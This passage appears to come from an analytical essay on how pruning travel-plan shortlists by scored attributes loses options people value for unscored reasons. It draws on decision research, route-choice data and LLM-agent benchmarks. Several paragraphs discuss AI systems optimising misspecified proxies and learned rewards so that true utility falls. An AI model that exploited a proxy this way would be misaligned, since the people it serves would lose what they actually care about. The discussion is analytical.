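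Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four must add up to no more than 100. Suppose the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16, and maximises a proxy, the sum of the first two. If it raises those two equally and lowers the other two equally, it passes through 5, 5, 5 and 5, the best available state, with a total of 20. It then continues to about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where the total is 14.1, lower than at the start. In the paper's own plots, utility also rises at first and later falls below its starting level, whichever pair of attributes the proxy contains.

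The theorem doesn't carry over directly to shortlists. Unscored attributes often can't get very bad. For example, a ticket can't be less refundable than non-refundable, which limits the loss on that concern. A generator that produces a few thousand plans also falls well short of the full optimisation in the model. And a person who dislikes every plan on the shortlist can refuse them all, while the robot in the model acts without asking. But refusing helps less if each new batch comes from the same search with the same scores.

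Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two solutions. The first is for the robot to keep every attribute outside the proxy at its starting level. If the proxy matches the person's utility at those levels, any gain in the proxy is also a gain in utility, but they concede that it is hard to hold a large and unknown set of attributes constant. The second is for the person to update the proxy regularly. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the robot could wreck an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the person reacts, so the safest course is to switch it off at once. They therefore assume that the robot never wastes resources. If the proxy then contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities, small enough changes that raise the proxy also raise utility. This is guaranteed only near the current state, and as the person gets more of the scored attributes, others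 may come to matter more.

### Later work on incomplete objectives

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* is often read as an argument for limiting how strongly a system optimises, to reduce the risk from a badly specified objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for example, lists it among works that discuss this approach.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that however small the error allowed in a proxy, some proxy within that limit is catastrophic. But the proof uses a specially constructed proxy, and the paper predicts, without proving it, that the most natural proxies will be well aligned if the condition on them is strong. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, by contrast, every proxy that omits an attribute eventually fails once the conditions hold, including natural ones such as "speed plus savings". The two results are compatible because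 the first concerns small errors of any kind and the second concerns an attribute that is missing altogether.

A similar problem arises when a system learns its scores from human judgements. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce outputs that score highly on a learned reward. The paper treats this reward as a weighted average of an output's true acceptability and a spurious component. Training then favours high-reward outputs, whose reward may be high because of the spurious component. In the paper's simple example, training lowers the true rate of acceptance even though the reward looked predictive beforehand. A score that sorts ordinary plans well may therefore be a poor guide to the plans a generator finds by maximising it.

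In experiments, some faulty proxies did no harm. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) trained agents on nine faulty proxies across four simulated environments and measured their true reward. Some proxies gave the right concerns the wrong weights, some used different measures for the same concept, and some covered only part of the relevant area. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways might push congestion onto local streets. With some proxies the true reward fell, in some cases abruptly as the agents became more capable. At least one proxy, which gave too little weight to movement, caused no such drop.

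### Simulations with missing criteria

Decision analysts have studied missing attributes since at least the 1980s. F. Hutton Barron's *Influence of missing attributes on selecting a best multiattribute alternative* (1987) was a forerunner of two simulation studies from 1996.

One of these studies, Stewart (1996), is reassuring. It simulated people whose ideal preferences were additive over a full set of criteria, then modelled them with some criteria missing or confused with one another and with inconsistent answers. Additive models still identified the ideal ordering well if these defects were moderate and the analyst modelled carefully enough how the value of extra performance changes with its level. The second condition matches Stewart's 1993 result on curved value functions. *Comparing the predictive validity of alternatively assessed multi-attribute preference models* (1996) also left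 out relevant attributes and added errors to the answers. It found that the quality of the predictions depended on how the analyst had questioned the person.

Stewart's options were all non-dominated from the start, so the simulation tested how well a model ranks the plans on a list. It doesn't show how many people would have preferred a plan that pruning had already removed. A missing criterion can do little damage to a ranking, since the person can still find D further down if the order is slightly wrong, but it can do a great deal of damage when pruning removes D from the list.

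Więckowski, Kołodziejczyk and Sałabun (2025) report the largest set of numbers, in *Assessing the impact of criteria removal on Multi-Criteria Decision-Making stability*. They generated 900,000 random decision problems, each with ten options and four to twelve randomly weighted criteria. They ranked the options with four common scoring methods, then removed the least important criterion, shared its weight equally among the rest and ranked the options again. They repeated this until the ranking changed or only two criteria were left.

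| Criteria at the start | Rankings changed by removing the least important one |
|---|---|
| 4 | 76–80% |
| 8 | 49–52% |
| 12 | 32–37% |

The ranges cover the four methods. We would expect the decline, because the least important of twelve criteria usually carries less weight than the least important of four. The share lost also falls in the skyline estimates when more attributes matter.

The percentages make the effect look larger than it is, because any change in the order counts, including a swap between the ninth and tenth options. When removing one criterion did change the ranking, the old and new rankings were still very similar, with an average correlation of about 0.95 with four criteria and between 0.97 and 0.98 with twelve, where 1 means identical. Więckowski and colleagues don't report how often the top option changed, which matters most to someone choosing a single plan. Their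 data were also random, without the conflicts that a real budget creates.

In another respect, the study understates the harm of leaving out criteria, because it always removed the least important one first. An unscored concern isn't necessarily the least important. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite research showing that firms often use too few criteria when they evaluate strategic options and that adding more leads to better decisions, which suggests that the missing criteria are not always trivial. For example, a traveller who may have to cancel could care more about a refund than about speed or savings.

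## Why concerns are left out and the loss goes unnoticed

Refunds matter to a traveller who may have to cancel, but a travel-planning system often won't score them. The traveller may not think about cancelling until a relative falls ill, or may assume that any travel planner would take it into account. They may care about refunds without being able to say how much one is worth. The designer may also have left refunds out of the scoring, in which case telling the system about them would have no effect. An open question such as "What matters to you?" would bring out a concern the traveller hadn't mentioned, but not one they had never thought of.

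### Objectives that people forget to list

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested how well people can list what they want from an important decision. In their first study, MBA students wrote down every objective relevant to choosing a business school, a choice they had all made recently. They then saw a master list of 28 possible objectives, such as location and the availability of electives. They ticked the ones that mattered to them, marked which of these matched something they had written, and ranked their ten most important.

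The 62 students who completed the task wrote 7.4 objectives on average. They then ticked 13.6 on the master list, but only 6.0 of these matched what they had written, so they missed the other 7.6. They also wrote 1.8 objectives that were not on the master list. Counting those would lower the share they missed from 56% to about half.

| Decision | People | Relevant objectives they had written | Relevant objectives they had missed | Missed one or more of their top five | Missed their most important |
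|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business school, full-time students | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 71% | 10% |
| Business school, weekend students | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 | 79% | 35% |
| Summer internship | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 | – | – |

The weekend students ranked their objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had written themselves. In the internship study, the students had not yet made their choice. They had a week to think about it, were reminded halfway through and encouraged to consult other people, and still missed more than half of their objectives.

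Keeney had seen something similar at Seagate Software, a company formed from about a dozen acquired firms. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with topics such as customers and shareholders, and let them amend their lists afterwards. Together they named 39 specific objectives, but the average executive named only 14, or 36%. The executives agreed as a group that the combined list represented what the company wanted, so we can't tell whether each of them would have called every item relevant.

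If travellers are like these students, a system that asks people what matters and scores options only on their answers will leave out about half of the concerns they would recognise as relevant.

### Whether the master list creates the concerns

One objection is that a list can suggest objectives people didn't have, and ticking a box takes almost no effort. The internship study provides some evidence on this. About five days later, the students rated each objective they had ticked from 1 (not important) to 9 (extremely important). The objectives they had written themselves averaged 7.4, and the ones they had missed averaged 6.8.

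Bond and colleagues also slipped two other items into every student's ratings. Mentoring other employees, which was not on the master list and which no student had mentioned, averaged 2.9. Improving communication skills was on the master list, but only five students had ticked it, and it averaged 4.7. The students were therefore not just approving of whatever they were shown.

The ratings can't show whether a student remembered an objective or acquired it by reading the list. Someone who had never thought about meeting senior managers might start to want this after seeing it on the list. But a student who acquired an objective this way would presumably still prefer an internship that met it.

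Bond and colleagues think the matching step also distorted the count by making the students' own lists look too complete. For example, one student matched "provides an enjoyable environment" to making good networking contacts.

The studies don't show that forgetting objectives leads to worse decisions, as Bond and colleagues acknowledge. A student who forgets an objective may still choose the same internship. When people can see every option, one that meets a forgotten objective may remind them of it. A traveller may realise that the trip could fall through only after noticing "full refund" next to plan D, and would miss that reminder if D had been pruned.

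### What helps people remember

In a second paper, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), the same researchers studied why people leave out objectives and how to help them include more. They first had students list their objectives for buying a poster, showed them a list of 36, and asked why they had missed so many. Of the 78 who gave usable answers, 49% said they had thought too narrowly and 36% said they had not thought hard enough. Only 6% said they could not put their objectives into words.

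The researchers also looked for narrow thinking in the 2008 data by dividing each master list into four categories. In the first study, students wrote 2.60 objectives in their best category and 0.58 in their worst, while an even spread would have given 1.84 and 1.36. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they identified each student's best and worst categories after counting. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap of about this size.

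Examples were a poor aid to memory in an experiment with 158 MBA students. Students who started with a blank page missed an average of 7.9 relevant objectives that they later identified on a master list. Those who started with four sample objectives missed 10.8, perhaps because the samples fixed their attention on similar items. A third group, given category names such as "personal costs", wrote longer lists than the blank-page group but also missed 7.9.

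Warning people that their lists were incomplete worked much better. In the largest experiment, 295 students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for choosing an internship and then received one of six requests to add more.

| Request | Objectives added |
|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing | 0.55 |
| The same, with a warning that most people miss over half | 2.77 |
| Warning, and add at least three | 3.08 |
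| Warning, and add at least six | 3.90 |
| Warning, and add at least nine | 4.87 |
| Warning, and four category names | 3.56 |

Adding the category names to the warning produced less than one extra objective, a difference that could be due to chance. Overall, the students rated the added objectives as highly as their original ones, so the requests did not just produce unimportant objectives. A planning system that ends its questions with "Anything else?" is making roughly the first request in the table, and 80% of students added nothing in response to that request.

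### Requirements that nobody states

A language model might fill some of these gaps, since its training data includes a lot of writing about what people want from a journey. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) studies requirements that users expect an AI system to meet but never mention. In one example, a person at a medical appointment tells an assistant to turn on Do Not Disturb. Silencing every call follows the instruction, but the person may still want emergency contacts to get through.

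Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models meet requirements that their instructions omit. They collected 60 plausible requirements for giving travel advice, explaining code and writing product descriptions. They wrote instructions that stated some requirements and omitted others, then checked the outputs against all of them. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an omitted requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for format requirements, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% for conditional requirements, such as warning about the weather under certain conditions. Refundability is also a conditional concern, because it matters only if the trip is cancelled.

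Yang and colleagues took some of the requirements in their study from instructions that developers had already written for similar tasks. The models met 65.2% of these without being told, so developers were often spelling out what the model would have done anyway. Writing every requirement down didn't ensure that the models followed them all, either. The models followed a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time on average, but GPT-4o followed only 85.0% of the requirements when the instructions contained 19.

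Relying on a model to meet unstated requirements is also risky because a new version may not meet the same ones. After one update, GPT-4o's answers were 48% less likely to be easy to skim when the instructions didn't ask for this. A designer who had left out the requirement because the old version met it would have no reason to check whether the new one did.

GPT-4o is now old, but models tested in 2026 also struggled with unstated requirements. *EComAgentBench* (2026) tested seven AI agents, models that can search and act on their own, on 662 shopping tasks. Their average accuracy was 51.8% when a request left at most one requirement unstated and 27.2% when it left three or more. Adding stated requirements caused no such drop. Some agents, including Anthropic's Opus, searched at length and asked the user a question in only 10–20% of tasks. OpenAI's models asked almost at once, and GPT-5.4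 did so in every task, but they did no better on the unstated requirements.

### Preferences that people cannot state when asked

A question helps only if the person has an answer. *AcCoRD* (2026), a test of how agents work with users, includes preferences that a user forms only after the agent brings up relevant information, so direct questions cannot reveal them. Scoring is difficult for the same reason, since someone who recognises a comfortable seat when they see one may not know how many centimetres to ask for.

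Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, tested this with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, such as price, neckline and material, participants could state a preference or ask for examples or a technical explanation. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature. They then stated a preference in 85% of cases after asking for examples and in 75% after asking for an explanation. As with the master list, the help may have created some of these preferences instead of uncovering them.

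Saracay and colleagues then built a shopping test with 300 simulated users, based on real records of fashion purchases and of film and book ratings. Each simulated user wanted one item but stated only a few preferences at first. An agent could talk with the user for up to five turns before recommending five items, from which the user chose one. When the users could answer any question, GPT-5.2 led them to the right item 57.0% of the time. When some of their preferences required an example or an explanation, its success rate fell to 27.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% when it received all the preferences at the start and 27.6% when it had to discover them.

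The five models tested did not usually offer technical explanations, so preferences that depended on such explanations stayed hidden. Stronger models have appeared since. The scores also depend on how the researchers decided which preferences a simulated user could state, which they inferred from past purchases and ratings rather than by asking people.

An agent can also look at people's past choices to learn what they don't say. *iPrefBench* (2026) distinguishes between missing details that an agent can infer from a user's history and those that only the user can supply. In Saracay and colleagues' test, past ratings did not help the two models that received them. One of them, GPT-4.1 mini, found the right fashion item for 34% of users with the history and 42% without it. Past bookings may be just as unhelpful for predicting whether a traveller cares about refunds if the traveller has never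 had a reason to cancel.

### Why the shortlist gives no sign of the loss

The traveller from the previous section who values a refund at 30 points loses 29% by choosing from a shortlist of A and C that omits D. A second traveller who values speed and savings in the same way but doesn't care about refunds would lose nothing from the same shortlist.

The system records nothing that distinguishes these two people. They see the same plans, have the same reasons to pick either one, and get the same utility from the plan they pick. If their satisfaction reflects what they got, they also give it the same rating. The traveller who wants a refund could complain, but only if they think of refunds and know that a refundable plan was available.

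The regret ratio doesn't distinguish them, because the system calculates it from speed and savings alone and gets zero for both.

Collecting more choices doesn't solve this either. Neither A nor C is refundable, so a million choices between them would contain no information about the value of a refund. The system could still learn a lot from them about how people trade speed for savings, and it might predict very accurately which plan a traveller will pick. An engineer could easily take that accuracy as evidence that the scores cover what people care about.

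Some evidence may arrive later. A traveller who has to cancel loses the fare, but is likely to blame bad luck or the airline's rules rather than the shortlist's lack of a refundable plan. A traveller might also reject the whole shortlist, which gives the system some evidence, though the reason could equally be the price or a change of plans. If the shortlist happens to include a refundable plan, people's choices can begin to show how much they value a refund.

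Saracay and colleagues could measure the loss because they knew which item each simulated user wanted. In their fashion test, GPT-5.2 left that item off the shortlist for 35 of 100 users. Another 9 had it on their shortlist but picked something else. All 100 users picked an item, so a shop that recorded only their choices would have counted 100 successful recommendations.

### Whether people notice that something is missing

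People might still sense that a list is incomplete, even if they can't say what is missing. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe a test of this that they published in 1978. They showed students a fault tree, a branching diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh labelled "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

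Other groups saw the tree with three of its main branches removed. If they had fully accounted for the missing causes, they would have added the whole share that the full-tree group gave those causes to "all other problems".

| Group | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share expected from the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
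| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students reassigned most of the pruned branches' share of failures to the branches they could still see. Those who saw the first pruned tree blamed the battery for 43.2% of failures, compared with 26.4% in the full-tree group. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start.

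These experiments concern causes of a breakdown, not options to choose from, and the groups that saw pruned trees were small. But the students had more help noticing omissions than a shortlist of travel plans usually provides. They were told in the instructions that the main categories probably didn't cover everything, and the diagram had a line for whatever was missing.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the result. People may underestimate causes that don't come readily to mind. They may be unsure where a cause belongs and count it under a branch they can see. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Russo and Kolzow found strong support for the explanation that people underestimate causes that don't come to mind, and some support for uncertainty about where causes belong, so part of the apparent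 forgetting is a difference in how people classify causes. They could not trace any of the effect to trust in the tree, so people can overlook a gap even without assuming that whoever drew the tree was thorough.

Knowledge of the subject helps somewhat. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by a pruned tree, though they still didn't adjust fully. Slovic and colleagues say their mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, were almost as insensitive as the students to what the tree left out. But their figures show some benefit, since the mechanics gave "all other problems" about half the share it was due, while students who saw the same pruned tree gave it 30% of that share.

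## How often people choose options that a shortlist would leave out

If a travel planner never shows plan D, its records can't be used to count how many people would have chosen it. To estimate that number, researchers need data on choices people made with every option open to them, and a way to work out which options a generator would have offered. Road trips come close to providing both. Drivers can take any route the roads allow, GPS devices record the routes they take, and software can then generate routes between the same two places.

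### Routes that generators fail to reproduce

Transport researchers use *coverage* to mean the share of observed trips that a route generator reproduces. Yao and Bekhor (2020), in *Experiments on route choice set generation using a large GPS trajectory set*, measured coverage on 6,000 car trips around Tel Aviv. They counted a generated route as a match if it shared at least 80% of the length of the driver's route. The fastest route alone covered 59% of the trips, or 37% if every road had to match.

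Yao and Bekhor then generated more routes with a link-penalty method, which finds the fastest route, adds 5% to the travel time of every road on it, and repeats this 25 times. This produced about 12 different routes per trip and 94% coverage. But most drivers seemed to prefer main roads even when these took longer, so a second version added 20% on local streets and 5% on bigger roads. Coverage rose to 97%, with 14 or 15 routes per trip.

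The 97% overstates how well the generator would work as a source of shortlists. Few people would read 14 routes, and another method that produced only about three per trip covered 74%. The 80% rule is also lenient, because a driver who leaves the generated route for the last fifth of the trip to avoid a dangerous junction still counts as covered. When every road had to match, coverage was 67%, and pooling five methods to get about 32 routes per trip raised it only to 76%. But exact matching is too strict, since GPS errors and trivial differences can keep a route from matching.

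Other studies compared people's routes with different lists. *An Empirical Study of the Deviation Between Actual and Shortest-Travel-Time Paths* (Tang, Levinson and Cheng) examined drives to work in Minneapolis–St. Paul. *Understanding individual routing behaviour* (Lima, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2016) followed 526 private cars in four European cities over 18 months and compared the routes drivers took on regular journeys with up to three suggestions from a popular online routing service. *Evaluating a data-driven approach for choice set identification* (Ton, Duives and colleagues, 2018) tested two methods of generating lists on bicycle trips in central Amsterdam. *Scalable Unsupervised Multi-Criteria Trajectory Segmentation and Driving Preference Mining* (Barth, Jepsen and colleagues, 2020) used 1.3 million car trips in Denmark to test whether any weighting of four criteria would make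 the driver's route optimal.

| Trips | Generated routes | Type of comparison | Chosen routes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tel Aviv, 6,000 by car | Fastest route | One optimum | 41% |
| Tel Aviv, same trips | 14 or 15 routes from the second link-penalty method | Several optima | 3% |
| Minneapolis–St. Paul, 124 by car | Fastest route | One optimum | 72% |
| Four European cities, regular journeys by car | Service's first suggestion | One optimum | 53% |
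| Four European cities, same journeys | Up to three suggestions | Several optima | 34% |
| Amsterdam, 2,819 by bicycle | Best route on each of three criteria | Several optima | 96% |
| Amsterdam, same trips | Up to 20 short routes | Several optima | 97% |
| Denmark, 1.3 million by car | Every route that is cheapest for some weights | All supported routes | 55% |

The studies also use different definitions of a match, so small gaps between the rows mean little. The rule was 80% overlap in Tel Aviv and Amsterdam and 90% in Minneapolis–St. Paul, while Lima and colleagues used the greatest distance between the two routes.

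The figures show that offering one route, or even three, leaves out many people's choices. They don't measure how often dominance pruning would remove the route a person took, because none of these lists is a skyline. A route missing from them might be dominated, but it might also be the best on a criterion the generator ignored.

The Amsterdam figures mostly result from the map. It was made for motor traffic, and although Ton and colleagues added some missing links, it still lacked many short cuts and pedestrian areas that cyclists use. When they inspected trips across the city centre, 25% passed through areas missing from the map, so neither generator could have produced those routes. A planner with an incomplete map will likewise miss good routes before it scores any. Ton and colleagues also list a study of cyclists in Copenhagen in which one of the two methods missed only 34% of routes.

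A shortlist built from more criteria includes more of the routes people take. In a study of Boston drivers that Ton and colleagues review, the best route on a single criterion matched between 8% and 34% of the observed routes, depending on the criterion. A shortlist of the best route on each of the 16 criteria matched 72%.

Drivers may also have already been choosing from a shortlist. In earlier studies, a single route covered only 23% to 47% of car trips, and Yao and Bekhor suggest that their higher figure of 59% reflects drivers following apps such as Waze and Google Maps. If so, the 59% partly measures how well one route generator reproduces another's output, and without an app, fewer people might have taken the fastest route.

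### Whether one set of weights explains a trip

The Danish study is the closest to a test of linear utilities. The four attributes were travel time, congestion, the number of junctions and how built-up the surroundings were. For each trip, the method of Barth and colleagues starts with some set of weights on these attributes and finds the route with the lowest weighted total. If that total is lower than the total for the driver's route, the method rules out all weights that rank the two routes in this order, picks new weights from those that remain, and tries again. It stops when no route has a lower total than the driver's or no weights are left.

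It found suitable weights for 590,251 of the 1,306,392 trips, or 45%. On the other 55%, the driver took an unsupported route. A shortlist can omit such a route and still have zero regret for every linear utility of these four costs.

Many of these routes were well short of optimal under any weights. Barth and colleagues also found the weights that came closest to explaining each trip, and the best route under those weights had a weighted total on average 13% lower than the route the driver took. Since the gap is zero for the 45% of trips that some weights explain fully, it must average about 24% for the rest.

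Some of the gap comes from stops shorter than three minutes, which did not end a trip in these data. A parent who quickly drops off a child on the way to work therefore appears to take a strange route to the office. To look for such stops, Barth and colleagues joined trips separated by short breaks, then cut each joined trip into the fewest pieces that were each the best route under some set of weights. Over 80% of the known breaks were within two road segments of a cut. But on the trips they used to compare methods, there were 2.39 cuts for every known break. One of the extra cuts marked a detour to a petrol station. Others may mark places where the driver's priorities changed, or where the estimates used to score routes were wrong.

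The test can't distinguish a route like B, which no other route dominates, from a route like D, which another route beats on every measure. It also leaves out distance, so a driver who took a short, slow road to save fuel could fail it for a sensible reason.

### Britain's power stations

In *Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?*, Trutnevyte (2016) used a computer model to find the cheapest way Britain could have met its electricity demand from 1990 to 2014. She gave the model historical costs where she could find them, then used the same costs to price what Britain actually built.

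Britain's actual path cost 16% more than the cheapest one with future costs discounted at 3.5% a year, and 12% more at 8%. To check whether errors in the data could explain this, the researcher ran the model 500 times at each rate with different cost, demand and technology assumptions. The actual path still cost 9% to 23% more. A planner that kept only paths within 5% of the lowest cost would therefore have dropped Britain's path in every run.

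Some of the difference between what was built and the model's solution was deliberate, because the model minimised cost and did not score competition, public support or the climate. In the early 1990s, companies built many gas-fired power stations, while the model's solution had more coal and nuclear. The regulator wanted new companies to enter a market that a few large producers dominated, and it let regional electricity companies pass the cost of buying from the newcomers on to their customers. Public support for nuclear power was uncertain. After 2005, climate policy favoured renewable sources that were too expensive for the model's solution.

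But the model used data on future gas prices and demand that nobody had in 1990. It left out some of the gas plants because gas prices rose after 2000, and it built less at the end because demand fell after 2008. Part of the 9% to 23% therefore comes from people not knowing what would happen. Trutnevyte does not separate this part from the cost of pursuing other goals. The path also resulted from decisions by many companies, regulators and governments, so nobody chose it as a whole.

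This again compares the actual path with a single optimum. If she had scored competition and emissions as well as cost, the actual path might have been on the skyline. She also cites interviews in Switzerland in which people with a stake in energy policy said they would accept 30% higher costs if the system served other goals, such as environmental protection or energy independence. She warns that people might not do what they say in interviews.

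### When a dominated choice is a mistake

People may also choose an option outside the shortlist because they made a mistake. A planner that shows only the fastest route helps a driver who would switch to that route after learning about it.

Tang and colleagues give two kinds of explanation for why commuters don't take the fastest route. Commuters may prefer a slower route because, as earlier research found, travellers also care about reliability, cost, avoiding stops and pleasant surroundings. They may also misjudge travel times, or stick to a habit because they don't want to look for something better. The four-city researchers likewise name both limited information and deliberate preference in an article for The Conversation. They mention a finding that people tend to choose routes that go south over equally long ones that go north. It is hard to think of a good reason for that, so a consistent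 pattern in people's choices doesn't prove that it reflects something they care about.

Studying experienced drivers doesn't resolve the question either. Lima and colleagues found that drivers who had made a journey more than 20 times tended to settle on one route. They knew that route well, but drivers who never try another road can't learn from experience whether it is faster.

Health insurance allows a cleaner test. American employers often offer several plans that differ in their *deductible*, the amount an employee must pay for care each year before the insurance starts to pay. Suppose two plans are identical except that one has a $500 lower deductible and a $600 higher annual premium. An employee who needs no care loses $600 by choosing that plan. One who needs a lot of care saves $500 on the deductible but still loses $100, so the plan with the low deductible costs more however much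 care the employee needs.

*Choose to Lose* (Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor, 2017) examines the choices of 23,894 employees at an American firm that offered a menu like this. Most of them chose a dominated plan, and the extra spending equaled 24% of their premiums. Neither their attitude to risk nor their expectations about their health could justify the choice, because another plan was cheaper whether they fell ill or not. Low earners were more likely to choose a dominated plan, and most employees did not switch to a better one the following year.

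The plans differed only in price and in how they shared costs, so most of the unscored concerns that might explain a choice of route don't apply. An employee with no savings might still prefer a higher premium, spread over the year, to the risk of a large bill in a single month. Bhargava and colleagues tested explanations like this with experiments in which people made hypothetical choices between plans. They concluded that neither the size of the menu nor an informed wish to avoid high deductibles was the main cause. Most of the people who chose dominated plans did not understand how the insurance worked.

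In *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, Liu and Sydnor (2022) estimate that at roughly half of the firms they studied, the high-deductible plan is financially better across a wide range of health needs, typically saving an employee more than $500 a year. People make similar mistakes with other benefits. *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024) examines both dominated health plans and the employer retirement contributions that employees miss by not saving enough to qualify.

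This evidence shows that a dominated choice can be an error even when most people make it, but we can't use it to estimate how many dominated choices are errors in other settings. The insurance researchers could check that one plan was cheaper whatever happened to the employee's health, and nearly everyone wants to pay less for the same cover. A route or a holiday has many more qualities that a person might care about and a table might leave out.

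### Telling errors from hidden reasons

One way to tell a mistaken choice from a real preference is to explain the options and see whether the person changes their mind. Suppose a traveller chooses plan D, and the system points out that B is better by five points on both speed and savings. The traveller will switch to B if they had misread the table, but will keep D if they want its refund.

A person who keeps their choice after a clear explanation probably has a reason for it. A switch is harder to interpret, because the person may have been mistaken, deferred to the system, or been unable to put their reason into words. A system that treats every switch as a corrected error will underestimate how often people have concerns it doesn't score.

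A second test is to change the options. If the traveller chose D because it is refundable, they should switch to B once B is also refundable. A traveller who picked D by misreading the scores has no reason to switch. Researchers can run this test without asking people to explain their choices, but they have to first guess what the concern is.

Whether a system should remove D depends partly on how many of the people who would choose it are mistaken. The earlier traveller, who averages the two scores and values a refund at 30 points, loses 22.5 points if D is removed. Someone who averages the scores but doesn't care about refunds would be mistaken to choose D, and removing it gains them 7.5 points if they then take A or C. If everyone who would choose D is like one of these two people and we count their points equally, removing D does more good than harm only if more than three-quarters of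 them are mistaken.

If the refund is worth only 10 points, the threshold drops to a quarter. The threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the score gap to the value of the concern. Removing a dominated health plan is therefore easier to justify than removing a refundable ticket, since the financial gap is large and the plans differ in little else. Keeping the plan on the list and explaining the gap would help people who would choose it by mistake without taking the option away from anyone else, although it makes the list longer.

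### Experiments that narrowed people's options

In some experiments, people did better when software removed most of their options. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds of a game about a forest fire on a grid of 100 tiles. At each step the player puts out one burning tile, and the fire may then spread from the others. The score is the number of tiles that never caught fire.

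An AI agent trained on the game rated every burning tile, and the system rescaled the ratings so that the worst tile got 0 and the best got 1. The player could choose only tiles whose rating was within a set tolerance of the best. A tolerance of 0 left almost no choice, while a tolerance of 1 allowed every burning tile. The system added small random amounts to the ratings of all tiles except the best, so that the choices changed smoothly with the tolerance.

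At the best tolerance, around 0.1, players earned 29.65% more reward than players who could choose any tile. They also did 2.31% better than the AI agent playing alone, although the agent was much better than unaided players. If the agent had been right about every tile, players could not have improved on its choices. The gain suggests that, once the system had removed the worst tiles, players sometimes picked a better tile than the one the agent rated highest.

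Such gains are unusual. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that empirical work typically does not find that people and AI do better together than either does alone. Straitouri and colleagues call their game a toy task and acknowledge that the result may not generalise. They also tried dozens of tolerances and reported the best, which tends to overstate a small advantage somewhat.

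Even if the result holds for other tasks, it doesn't show that narrowing is safe when people care about things the score leaves out. The researchers gave every player the same goal, which the AI agent had also been trained on, and doubled the pay of the 10% with the highest scores. A player who wanted to save a particular corner of the forest would have counted as playing badly.

The researchers also needed the score to choose the tolerance. Their method tries different tolerances, measures the reward people earn with each, and concentrates on the ones that do best. A travel planner could measure speed and savings this way, but the results would not include the value of a missing refund. The method would then tend to narrow the options too much, because it would count the benefit of removing plans with low scores but not the loss of plans with other merits.

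Straitouri and colleagues allow for people who know things that the AI doesn't, such as a doctor who has learned something from talking with a patient that is hard to put into numbers. In their model, this knowledge helps the person earn more of a predefined reward. But a patient who would accept a shorter life in exchange for fewer side effects wants a different reward.

Newer work measures what is lost when an AI narrows a person's options, but only for questions of fact. In *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026), the AI must build a set of candidate answers that recovers what the person missed without losing what the person already knew. The second requirement is close to what a traveller needs from a shortlist. But researchers can check it only when they know the right answer, and for a traveller choosing between A, B, C and D, the right answer depends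 on what they want.

A modified fire game could directly test the effect of concerns that the AI agent doesn't score. Researchers could give each player a private goal, such as protecting one corner of the forest, and pay them partly for achieving it, while the agent continued to rate tiles by the total number saved. The tolerance at which players earned the most would show how much narrowing people can accept from a system that doesn't know everything they want.

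## Ways to keep plans that the scores undervalue

A system can keep plan D on the list without modeling why someone might want it. D scores 55 for speed and 40 for savings, 5 points below B on each, so dominance pruning removes it. A more cautious rule would keep a plan that scores only slightly lower.

### Requiring a clear margin

Under *relaxed dominance*, the system drops a plan only if another plan beats it by more than a set margin on every score. With a margin of 5, D stays because B beats it by exactly 5 on each score.

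The margin gives some protection to people who care about things the scores leave out. If the system drops a plan p, then some plan s that it keeps beats p by more than the margin on every score, by the same step-by-step argument as for the dominance guarantee. Someone with a monotone utility over the scores can therefore prefer p to s only if p's unscored merits outweigh its combined loss on all the scores.

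As before, f is a person's utility from the scores and G is the most that unscored concerns can add. Let m be the margin, and suppose f is the average of the scores. The average for s is then more than m points above that for p. If G is no larger than m, p can't be this person's favourite, so they lose nothing when it is pruned. If G is larger, they lose less than G − m. With a margin of 5, someone who values a refund at 30 points loses less than 25 points, compared with up to 30 under the ordinary skyline. The same limit holds for people who judge plans by the weaker of two scores or by the square root of their product, because adding m points to every score raises those utilities by at least m.

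The margin also fixes some of the earlier failures unrelated to refunds. The traveller with a maximum of 58 for speed can take D. Plan X, which was certain to score 58 and 44, is kept even though plan Y's averages were slightly higher. The slow night train with a bed stays even with a margin of zero, since the fast train's bed is no more comfortable. But a margin only helps when the gap is small. If B scored 61 and 46, the system would drop D again, and the traveller with the speed maximum would have nothing to choose.

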